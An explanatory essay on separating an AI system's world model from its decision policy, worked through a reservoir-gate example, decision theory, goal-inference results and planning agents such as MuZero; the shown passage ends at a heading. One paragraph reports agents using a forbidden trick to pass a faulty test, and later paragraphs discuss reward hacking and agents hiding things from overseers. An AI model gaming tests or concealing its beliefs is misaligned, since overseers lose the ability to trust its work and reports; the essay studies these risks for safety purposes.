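# Separating an AI system's world model from its decision policy

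## What it means to separate beliefs from choices

An AI system that acts needs information about what each possible action would lead to and which results are better. A *world model* is the part of a system, or the information in it, that predicts what follows from taking an action in a given situation. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does. Engineers can build these as separate parts or let one training process shape both together, as happens with today's language models. Several proposals for safer AI, including Guaranteed Safe AI, the Scientist AI and computer scientist Yann LeCun's objective-driven design, depend on keeping them separate.

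### A reservoir gate

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A controller operates the gate of a reservoir above a town, and each evening it either holds the water or releases some. If it holds and heavy rain comes, the town floods, a loss of 100 in whatever unit one likes. If it releases and the night stays dry, the town runs short of water, a loss of 20. The other two combinations cost nothing. Tonight the chance of heavy rain is 0.3. Holding has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and releasing has 0.7 × 20 = 14, so the controller releases. On another evening the chance is 0.1, the expected losses are 10 and 18, and the controller holds. Its goal is the same on both evenings; only the forecast differs. (The two options cost the same when the chance is one in six.)

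*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the standard terms for an agent acting in a world it can only partly observe. The *state* $s$ is everything about the reservoir and the weather that affects what happens next, including a storm that no instrument has detected yet. An *observation* $o$ consists of instrument readings, such as the water level and air pressure. An *action* $a$ is holding or releasing water. The *transition function* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after an action, and a world model approximates this function.

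Since the controller cannot see the state, it works from the history $h$ of its observations and actions. Its *belief* is the probability it assigns to each state given that history, $p(s \mid h)$. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1 to an approaching storm, and then the barometer falls, which happens four times as often before a storm as before a dry night. The odds of a storm rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 0.31, and the controller opens the gate.

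The *goal* is the table of losses, or equivalently a value $U$ for each outcome, with a loss of 100 counting as −100. A *planner* is a procedure that searches over actions, using the world model to predict results and the goal to score them. For a single decision it computes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid h, a)\, U(s').$$

Everything the controller believes sits in $p$, and everything it is for sits in $U$.

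A different controller opens the gate whenever the forecast chance of rain is above one in six and otherwise keeps it shut. It makes the same decisions as the planner every evening, but neither the 100 nor the 20 appears in it. Engineers could obtain such a rule by fitting a network to a skilled operator's decisions, or by trial and error with rewards. Suppose the town then builds an embankment that cuts the flood loss to 40. At a 0.3 chance of rain, the expected loss is now 12 from holding and 14 from releasing. The planner switches to holding as soon as someone changes the 100 to 40, but the threshold rule keeps releasing until someone retrains it.

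An *end-to-end trained policy* is the general version of that second controller. Training adjusts all its parameters together to improve its outputs and reserves none of them for beliefs. The policy can still contain beliefs because, as Zhu observes, acting well often requires a policy to capture something of how its environment works, even if nobody trained it to. The meaning of "world model" also varies between fields. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that computer-vision researchers often mean a generator of coherent video, whereas in reinforcement learning (training by reward) the term means learned transition structure. The safety proposals need the reinforcement-learning sense, because a video that looks right does not by itself show what would have happened if the gate had stayed shut.

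### How present language-model agents learn

Most AI agents in use in 2026 run on language models, which have no hand-written loss table or transition function. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a typical training process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models. The largest model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then trains with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of agents at work. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, copies of the model work in a software sandbox, use a search engine or talk with a simulated user. An automatic checker scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more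 likely. The team trains five specialists this way, merges their weights into a single model, and finishes with a round of training on demonstrations.

Predictions and choices end up in the same weights, and Zhu gives a short argument for why. Write an agent's experience out as one long text: the task $g$, an observation, an action, the next observation, and so on. A network that predicts this text token by token learns the product

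$$p(a, o' \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h, g)\; p(o' \mid h, a, g).$$

The factor $\pi$ is a policy, since it gives the probability of each action. The other factor is a world model, since it gives the probability of the next observation $o'$ after an action. One network computes both, the policy when the next stretch of text is an action and the world model when it is an observation.

Reinforcement learning then works on those shared weights with a loss that concerns only actions. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, write it in a general form:

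$$L_{RL}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $A_t$, the advantage, is a number computed from the rewards that is high when an action turned out well. No term in the loss measures forecast accuracy, so a change to $\theta$ that earns more reward lowers the loss even if it distorts what the network would predict about rain. An operator who put such a model in charge of the reservoir gate could ask it for the chance of rain, but the answer would come from the same weights that training had adjusted to earn reward.

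In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 7% of agents working alone on a programming problem used a forbidden trick to pass a faulty test, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's trick accepted. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the fault every time. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace misbehaviour more generally to training in which a model may pick up human drives from human text and is then rewarded for the effects of its outputs. They want predictors that training never rewards for those effects.

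### Module, training signal, interface

"Separate" can mean several things here, and a design can have one of them without the rest.

*Separation by module* means that different components compute beliefs and choices. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing program with a learned model of the game and a search procedure that plans with it. The model is a separate module, but it is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves. Nothing in training requires its internal state to match the real board or to be readable by a person.

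*Separation by training signal* means that beliefs are trained only for accuracy, and choices for reward or a stated goal. PaW, the method of Lu and colleagues, comes close to this inside a single network. When a language agent acts during reinforcement learning, the environment's response arrives anyway, so PaW adds a second loss for predicting that response:

$$L_{PaW}(\theta) = L_{RL}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{WM}(\theta).$$

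The reward-based loss applies to the action tokens, and the prediction loss $L_{WM}$ applies to the observation tokens. With one standard training algorithm, adding the prediction loss raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, from 70.0% to 77.9%. The gain was smaller for a seven-billion-parameter model, from 77.6% to 80.6%. After training, the agent chooses each action directly from the history without writing out a prediction, so an overseer has nothing extra to read.

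PaW only partly separates beliefs from choices, because both losses update the same parameters $\theta$, so reward can still alter what the network predicts. The weight $\lambda$ also shrinks as the agent's average return approaches the maximum, so training puts less weight on accurate prediction as the agent gets better at the task. Sharing parameters in this way is common. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) also uses one set of parameters for predicting states and picking actions, as a warm-up before further training. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) contrasts PaW and similar methods with WM-PPO, which uses a separate model to predict what each candidate action would lead to.

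*Separation by interface* means that the system writes out its beliefs before it acts, in a form that people or other programs can query. This needs no special training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, includes systems that prompt a frozen language model to describe what an action would do. One of them, the web-browsing agent WebDreamer, describes in words how a page would change after each candidate click and scores those descriptions before choosing. The same ordinary language model can play every part. In the reservoir example, a chatbot would be instructed to write "if I hold, the level will pass the flood mark by morning" before it touches the gate. People can read and correct such a sentence, which is an advantage over the many language agents that the survey calls "largely reactive". Li and colleagues also report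 that WebDreamer's descriptions were competitive with raw page code for judging actions a short way ahead, but that this format degraded fastest as plans grew longer.

The safety proposals rely on these properties to different degrees. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the Scientist AI relies most on the training signal and separates prediction from "outcome-seeking agency". Guaranteed Safe AI needs an explicit world model that a checking procedure can use.

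### When separation costs nothing

Dividing a system in two could make it act worse, since the part that predicts no longer knows what its predictions are for. There is one well-understood setting where this worry is provably empty. Let $x$ be the distance of the reservoir's level from its target and $a$ the flow through the gate, and suppose that

$$x' = Ax + Ba + w, \qquad o = Cx + v,$$

where $w$ and $v$ are Gaussian noise (random disturbances that follow the bell curve) and each step costs $Qx^2 + Ra^2$. The *separation principle* of control theory states that the best possible controller comes from two independent designs. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, turns the gauge readings into a best estimate $\hat{x}$, and its design makes no use of the costs $Q$ and $R$. A regulator then sets $a = -K\hat{x}$, and the design of the gain $K$ makes no use of the noise.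 The regulator treats the estimate as if it were the true level, a property that control theorists call *certainty equivalence*.

Given the history, the expected squared distance is $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \hat{x}^2 + \Sigma$, where $\hat{x}$ is the estimate and $\Sigma$ is the variance of the estimation error. If the estimate is 2 and the variance is 0.5, the expected squared distance is 4.5. Opening the gate shifts the true level and the estimate by the same amount, so the error between them doesn't change. No action can change the variance, so the regulator can ignore it without doing any worse.

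Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, list the assumptions behind the separation principle: linear dynamics and measurements, Gaussian noise of known size, a quadratic cost, and an estimator that receives a copy of every action. Georgiou and Lindquist prove in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) that the principle also holds for a wider class of noise, provided the feedback loop is mathematically well-posed.

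The original gate problem violates the quadratic assumption. At a 0.3 chance of heavy rain, the most likely outcome is a dry night. A controller that treated that outcome as certain would hold the water, with an expected loss of 30 when it could have achieved 14. This is easy to fix by passing the full probability distribution to the planner, as the maximisation above does.

A deeper problem arises when actions change how well the system will know the state later. Control theorists call this the *dual effect*, and the separation principle requires that it be absent. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives a small numerical example, which can be applied to the reservoir by imagining a gauge that becomes less reliable as the water moves further from its normal mark. The gauge's noise variance is $1 + x^2$, where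 $x$ is the water's distance from the mark, and the variance of the controller's prediction before the next reading is 2. If the action keeps the expected level at the mark, the noise variance is 1 and the reading reduces the prediction variance from 2 to about 0.67. If the action moves the expected level by 2, the noise variance is 5 and the reading reduces the prediction variance only to about 1.43. An estimator and a regulator designed separately don't account for this difference.

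The loss can be severe. In *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) keep the linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost, but make the sensor's signal depend on the current action. They construct cases in which the standard controller's action exactly cancels that signal, so the controller gets no information from the sensor, and the action is locally the worst one available. In their simulations, the standard controller remained optimal when its preferred action was far from the one that cancels the signal, so breaking the assumption does not always worsen control. For nonlinear systems in general, though, *Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) treats the breakdown as inherent to control based on estimates.

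The two components can still be separate, but they can't be designed independently. A planner can act optimally if it works from the full belief and accounts for how each action will make later beliefs more or less certain, though Corva notes that the full calculation is generally intractable. Language agents are well outside the setting where independent design is safe, since they open files, run tests and ask questions largely to get information.

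### Three claims for separation

The case for separation therefore has to rest on benefits other than performance, and its advocates claim three.

One reason to separate beliefs from choices is that a separate world model is easier to inspect. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable". People or programs could then find a wrong belief about the river before the system moves the gate. MuZero shows that putting the model in its own module is not enough to make it inspectable.

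An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it reports what the system believes most probable. A controller that reports its belief of 0.3 is honest even if that belief is badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a predictor has no incentive to distort its answers if it gains nothing from their effects. This argument depends on the right training signal, which dividing the system into modules would not provide.

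The remaining claim is that separation makes it easier to give a system the right goals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that many desirable safety specifications (precise statements of which outcomes are acceptable) require a world model that describes the system's environment. With such a model, the town's engineers could write "no flood" as a condition on the river itself. If they used a reward computed from a gauge instead, the reward would also be high when the gauge jammed at a safe reading. But they can write the condition on the river only if the model contains something that corresponds to a flood and they can find it.

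## What an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs and goals

All three claims would be much weaker if an observer could work out a system's beliefs and goals by watching what it does. An end-to-end trained policy would then be as open to inspection as a planner, and nobody would need to build the world model and the decision policy separately. But an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can't determine either its beliefs or its goal from its choices alone, however many they watch. If they do know the goal, and the agent is good at reaching many kinds of goals, they can learn a surprising amount from its choices about the world it acts in.

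### Savage's theorem and its gap

The classic attempt to read beliefs off choices is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It starts with a set of *states*, exactly one of which is the true one, and a set of outcomes. An *act* $f$ gives an outcome $f(s)$ for every state $s$. The observer knows which of any two acts the chooser would prefer, and nothing else. Savage proved that if these preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, there are a probability $p$ and a utility function $u$ such that the chooser always prefers the act with the higher value of

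$$V(f) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(f(s)).$$

Only one probability function $p$ fits the agent's choices, and the utility function $u$ is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Choices alone therefore seem to determine the agent's beliefs and goals separately.

The catch is that $u$ gives an outcome the same value in every state, and nothing in the choices shows that the chooser values outcomes that way. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, works through the difficulty, which Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane had pressed in 1990. Take any other probability $q$ that rules out no state, and let the value of an outcome vary with the state:

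$$u_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\, u(x).$$

If $q(s)\,u_s(x) = p(s)\,u(x)$ for every state $s$ and outcome $x$, replacing the probabilities $p$ and utility $u$ with $q$ and $u_s$ leaves every act's score unchanged, and so every preference too. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a cash prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. Their indifference implies that they give the event a probability of one half if money is worth the same to them either way, but one third if money is worth twice as much to them when the event happens.

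The same problem arises with the reservoir controller. On the original account, it assigns heavy rain a probability of 0.3, with losses of 100 for a flood and 20 for a shortage. On a rival account, the probability is 0.6 and the losses are 50 and 35. The expected loss from holding water is then 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the expected loss from releasing it is 0.4 × 35 = 14, the same as on the original account. Relative to the original, the rival account weights losses by 0.5 on a rainy night and 1.75 on a dry one, which is unusual but consistent.

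The controller's reactions to barometer readings cannot show which account is right, because the evidence multiplies the weight of rainy nights by the same factor on both. For example, a fall in the barometer, which happens four times as often before a storm as otherwise, raises the chance of rain to 0.63 on the original account and to 0.86 on the rival one. The expected losses then differ between the accounts, but on both, the expected loss from holding is still 8.6 times that from releasing.

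| Situation | Chance 0.3, losses 100 and 20 | Chance 0.6, losses 50 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | hold 30, release 14: releases | hold 30, release 14: releases |
| After the barometer falls | hold 63.2, release 7.4: releases | hold 42.9, release 5.0: releases |
| After something makes rain a third less likely | hold 20, release 16: releases | hold 20, release 21: holds |

The difference matters once someone changes only one part. Suppose an engineer infers the rival account from the controller's record, builds a planner with losses of 50 and 35, and connects it to a good forecast that gives 0.3. The expected loss is 15 for holding and 24.5 for releasing, so despite the better forecast, the controller now keeps the gate shut when opening it would minimise the town's real expected loss.

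The two accounts disagree only in the last row of the table, where the controller could make rain a third less likely, say by seeding clouds far upwind. This would move probability from rainy nights to dry ones, which affects the two accounts differently. Many decision theorists have concluded that choices identify beliefs only when the chooser can influence which state occurs. Baccelli disputes this, arguing that beliefs can be identifiable without such influence and that some theories other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem. But he doesn't think this makes the problem less embarrassing for people who want to define beliefs by choices. An observer can also avoid the problem by assuming that values don't depend on the state, which may be sensible, but the choices themselves don't establish that assumption.

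Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Someone who thinks beliefs are just patterns of choice would disagree, and could reply that the two accounts describe the same controller. Elliott's point is easier to see with a machine than with a person. If engineers built the controller as a planner, one of its stored numbers is the forecast, and there is a fact about whether that number is 0.3.

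### Jeffrey's version

Savage's theorem also asks for a great many imaginary choices. Since an act can attach any outcome to any state, the observer has to know how the controller would rank an act that brings a flood on a dry night. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted a theory that leaves the chooser's actual beliefs about causes alone, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives an introduction to it. In this theory "the gate stays shut", "it rains" and "the town floods" are all propositions, and each has both a probability and a utility. If a proposition $A$ divides into two cases $A_1$ and $A_2$ that exclude each other, then

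$$U(A) = \frac{P(A_1)\,U(A_1) + P(A_2)\,U(A_2)}{P(A)}.$$

The utility of holding the water is therefore the average utility of the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is given that the controller holds it.

Preferences alone still provide a test of belief here. Suppose the chooser likes $A$ and $B$ equally, and a third proposition $C$, which excludes both, either more or less than those two. If the chooser is also indifferent between "$A$ or $C$" and "$B$ or $C$", then the chooser considers $A$ and $B$ equally probable, because adding either one as an alternative to $C$ changes how much the chooser likes the result by the same amount. One of the axioms requires this test to give the same result for every suitable $C$.

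Even so, the preferences fix less than they do in Savage's theory. Broome notes that utilities are unique only up to a *fractional linear* transformation. The probabilities change along with them:

$$U' = \frac{aU + b}{cU + d}, \qquad P' = P\,(cU + d),$$

where $ad - bc$ is positive and $cU + d$ is positive for every proposition. (The new probabilities may need rescaling so that they add up to one.) When $c$ isn't zero, some of what counted as value now counts as probability. Abram Demski's post *Probability is real and value is complex* gives a picture of this. Draw each proposition as an arrow, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its utility as the vertical one. The arrow for "$A_1$ or $A_2$" is then the sum of the arrows for the two cases, and the slope of an arrow is its utility. Turning the whole drawing through a suitable angle changes all the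 probabilities and utilities but leaves the slopes in the same order.

Suppose the reservoir controller hasn't decided yet and is equally likely to hold or release water, with a 0.3 chance of rain either way. We can multiply the probability of each result by one plus a hundredth of its loss, which doubles the weight of a flood, adds a fifth to the weight of a shortage and leaves the other weights unchanged. Dividing each loss by the same factor gives 50 for a flood and about 17 for a shortage. In the new description, the gate's position is evidence about the weather, because the chance of rain is 0.46 if the controller holds and 0.26 if it releases. The expected losses are about 23 and 12, so releasing is still preferred, and the ranking of all other propositions is unchanged too.

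A reader of the post objected that someone who takes the weather to be independent of their own choice has already ruled this description out. That seems right for the reservoir, since nobody thinks that opening a gate is a sign of a dry night. In reply to a different reader, Demski accepts that one can choose axioms that forbid the rotation, such as Savage's, but considers this cheating. An observer who rules out the strange description is relying on a belief about weather and gates that didn't come from the controller's choices. Ruling it out also doesn't exclude the state-dependent description, in which the chance of rain is 0.6 whether the gate is open or shut. Without an added assumption, the rotation is impossible only if the chooser's utilities have no upper or lower limit, because the multiplier would then make some probability negative.

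### Agents that make mistakes

Savage and Jeffrey both assume an agent whose choices are perfectly consistent. Those of people and trained systems aren't, so an observer also has to ask how well the agent's behaviour serves its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers this question for an observer who knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, but doesn't know the agent's goal.

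We can describe an agent by a pair consisting of a reward function $R$ and a planner $D$. A planner here is any rule, sensible or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair explains a policy $\pi$ if $D(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair explain the policy.

Suppose a human operator opens the gate whenever the chance of rain is above one in six. The gate's records fit four different explanations. The operator could mind a flood five times as much as a shortage and choose well, care about nothing and follow the rule out of habit, want only to make exactly these gate movements, or want floods and shortages and get every decision backwards.

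Scientists usually deal with this kind of excess by preferring the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann test that remedy. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Any pair that explains the policy yields the policy when one runs it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanations from habit and from a desire for these exact movements consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, which puts them close to the minimum. The backwards operator costs two minus signs. Define the reversed planner by $(-D)(R) = D(-R)$, and then

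$$(-D)(-R) = D(R) = \pi.$$

A pair with the opposite goal is therefore about as simple as the sensible pair, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the operator wants to protect the town or flood it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the empty ones, because a full account of a person has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about complexity as a conjecture, but the problem hardly depends on it, because the reversed pair is enough to cause it.

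A more technical objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. The results hold only for languages in which simple operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a function, take little code, as they do in nearly all languages anyone would use.

The argument depends on the observer having only simplicity as a guide. People routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hold that they can't be learned from observation. The builders of an AI system have some knowledge beyond what they observe of its behaviour, because they know what they rewarded, but the same training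 can be compatible with more than one goal.

### When the observer knows the goal

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Goal inference derives a goal from a policy and a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address the remaining case, recovering a world model from an agent's policy and goals.

Their agents are *goal-conditioned*, which means that the policy takes a goal as an input along with the history and returns an action. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the state in full and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, each of them now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal may also offer alternative sequences.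 Its *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{success of the best possible policy}).$$

An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues set this bound on the agent's competence but assume nothing about how it works, how it was trained or whether its preferences are consistent.

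The observer gives the agent either-or goals and looks at its first move. Suppose that a flood follows with probability 0.3 when the reservoir is full and the controller holds the water, and that the observer wants to find this number. The controller can meet the observer's goal in two ways. It can hold the water now and then see at most $k$ floods in the next 20 evenings on which the reservoir is full and it holds, or it can release the water now and then see more than $k$ floods in those 20 evenings. The first move is there only to show which option the controller has picked, so the observer doesn't have to wait for the 20 evenings to pass.

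With $k = 5$, the chance of at most five floods is 0.42 and the chance of more is 0.58, so an ideal controller releases. With $k = 6$, the chance of at most six is 0.61, so it holds. The observer raises $k$ from zero, finds that the controller first holds at $k^* = 6$, and estimates the probability as $(k^* - \tfrac{1}{2})/20 = 0.275$. A controller with a failure rate of 0.1 would lead to the same estimate. It can take the worse branch only where that branch is at least nine tenths as likely to succeed as the better one, which is not the case at $k = 5$ or $k = 6$.

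Each evening in the question uses two subgoals, one for reaching the full reservoir and holding, and one for the result. With the opening move, 20 evenings make a goal of depth 41. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of any transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075. At $n = 1001$ it is $\sqrt{0.5/900}$, or about 0.024. Greater depth can compensate for frequent failure. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ might succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at depth 1001 the bound is still about 0.071.

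The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the dam has a 0.001 probability of failing overnight, the bound for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ at depth 1001 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent may never have to learn some low-probability transitions, but these are often the ones that matter to anyone concerned with disasters.

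The argument requires long goals. Richens and colleagues call an agent *myopic* if it pursues only goals that it must reach immediately after its first action, and they prove that even an optimal myopic agent need not have learned any transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which every action leads to the same results with the same probabilities. Every choice is then equally good, whatever those probabilities are, so the agent's choices carry no information about them. A myopic agent only has to rank its actions, whereas answering the twenty-evening question also requires comparing an unknown probability with a count.

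A better-known result, published by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970, is often summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Richens and colleagues think it proves much less. On their reading, Conant and Ashby show, under strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule, which they then call a model. But even an object that never responds to its surroundings, such as a gate rusted shut, follows a fixed rule.

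### The experiment and a 2026 extension

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their questions on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. At every depth the agents failed some goals completely, so they never had the guaranteed limit on the failure rate that the theorem requires. The questions still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. The average error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate down to 0.04.

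With questions of depth 200, the average error was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for agents with 10,000. Tripling the depth of the questions improved neither figure, so the remaining error presumably came from what the agents had failed to learn. The experiment is good evidence that questioning can recover a world model from an imperfect agent. However, every agent tested planned with an explicit world model, even though the questioning used only its choices. The claim that agents without an explicit model also contain a recoverable one therefore rests entirely on the proof.

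Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the proof's assumptions, including that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that tossed a coin between the two branches would succeed at least half as often as the best policy and reveal nothing, so Cifuentes has to require $\delta$ below one half. The bound is also looser. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.032 at depth 1001.

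Cifuentes also finds much simpler questions for agents that don't randomise. The goal "at most six floods in 20 evenings" covers tens of thousands of possible sequences, but a question needs only two. The controller can be asked to choose between one flood in a single evening and several evenings in a row without one. With a flood probability of 0.3, an ideal controller chooses the flood over four clear evenings (0.3 against 0.24) but not over three (0.3 against 0.34). Those two choices place the probability between 0.28 and 0.32. With questions of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the square-root rate in the original bound.

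The other assumption was that the agent sees the state in full, but the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Moving at random is an optimal way to carry out the goals used in the proof, because it eventually reaches the right state and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent uses its knowledge only to choose its first move. Such an agent could achieve its goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes warns that adding a time penalty might make the result false.

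The goals also have to be about the real states. If they are only about what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, when all states look the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. In the reservoir example, a controller with the goal "no flood" needs a model of the river, whereas one with the goal "the gauge reads normal" may need only a model of the gauge. This limits what we can conclude about present language agents, because automatic checkers score them in training on things such as test results and final answers, which can differ from what the user wanted.

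### Beliefs, plans and the assumption of a known goal

The questions recover the environment's true behaviour to within the error bound, but the agent may believe something different. Richens and colleagues say this explicitly and offer a variant that recovers the agent's beliefs. If the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, the same questions recover that model, with the same bound. But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model and acts on it, which is a large part of what we want to find out. The original theorem is of little use for finding false beliefs, because an agent that is badly wrong about the river will fail at goals involving the river and so no longer meet the theorem's condition.

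The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent plans. A controller could in principle be a huge table listing the right first move for every question anyone might ask. Someone could recover the transition probabilities from the table, yet the controller would never predict a river level or compare two courses of action. Richens and colleagues say that the policy encodes a world model but make no claim about how the agent uses it.

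The most important condition is that the observer knows the controller's goal, because otherwise behaviour can't separate beliefs from goals. Suppose the controller is averse to floods and ignores the goals the observer sets. Asked to choose between few floods and many, it picks few at every value of $k$. An observer who assumes it is pursuing the stated goal would conclude that the probability of a flood is about zero, though the controller may know that it is 0.3. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since such a controller fails many of the goals it receives. But an observer who sees only its answers can't tell an optimistic forecast from a strong dislike, just as the records of the gate couldn't be used to tell a 0.3 chance from a 0.6 chance.

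Richens and colleagues hope that their method will help with oversight. They point out that the recovered model becomes more accurate as agents become more capable over long horizons, which is when reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) becomes a serious worry. This property is attractive, but the method is still far from practical. It examines one combination of state, action and next state at a time, and even the toy environment has 2,000 of those. It also needs an agent that sincerely pursues any goal it is given, which is especially hard to assume of a system that might be hiding something. Most researchers looking for world models in trained networks examine the internal activations instead.

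Still, under the theorem's conditions, an end-to-end policy that reliably reaches long-horizon goals contains a world model, even if nobody set out to build one. Designers of highly capable agents therefore can't really choose whether to have a world model, but they can choose where it sits and what trains it. The town's engineers might put a model of the river in its own module and train it only on the accuracy of its forecasts. If they instead train a single network to make good gate decisions, that network will probably also contain a model of the river, mixed in with everything else it learned to earn its reward.

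## How planning agents learn and use an explicit model

Engineers who build the river model as a separate module must still choose what it should learn to predict. It could predict the next instrument readings, only the rewards that follow from each action, or a compressed summary of the future in a format the system learns for itself. Working agents exist for each choice, and their models can contain very different information about the same river.

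### One decision, step by step

Suppose the town floods when the reservoir rises above 10 metres and runs short of water when it falls below 6. Opening the gate for a night lowers the level by 3 metres. This evening the gauge reads 8 metres and the barometer is falling.

The controller first uses a learned function $\phi$ to compress its history of readings $h$ into a list of numbers, $z = \phi(h)$, called an *embedding*. The world model then predicts the next embedding from the current one and a candidate action, and uses that prediction as input to predict one night further ahead. A chain of these predictions is called a *rollout*. Here the model predicts that rain will add 4 metres tonight and that the town will use 1 metre tomorrow. The planner scores each rollout with the usual losses, 100 for a night of flooding and 20 for a night of shortage.

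| Plan | Level after tonight | Level after tomorrow | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | 12 | 11 | 200 |
| Hold, release | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Release, hold | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Release, release | 9 | 5 | 20 |

The controller opens the gate, but it commits only to this first action. By the next evening the gauge reads 9.5 metres, and a second storm is forecast to add 2 metres. Holding would now take the level to 11.5 and releasing would take it to 8.5, so the controller drops last night's plan and opens the gate again. Control engineers call this routine *model predictive control*. As Zhu notes, fresh observations reduce the harm from forecast errors, because the controller replans from the new reading instead of following last night's rollout.

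Twenty evenings allow more than a million plans, so a planner that looks far ahead has to search selectively. MuZero, the game-playing program, uses three learned functions for this. One encodes the board or screen. Another takes an embedding and an action and returns the next embedding and a reward. The last returns a *value*, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, and a *policy prior*, a first guess at how good each action is. MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, and at each branching point it follows the action with the largest

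$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value the search has found so far after that action, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $\pi$ is the policy prior and $c$ is close to constant. The second term steers the search towards actions with a high prior probability and few visits. When the search reaches a new position, it adds the position to the tree and uses its value to update the averages along the path that led there. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero repeats this 800 times for each move in a board game and 50 times for each move in an Atari game. It then picks an action according to how often the search visited each one.

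Dreamer, another line of agents, does its rollouts in advance to train a policy. The policy then picks each action without further rollouts.

### What each family trains its model to predict

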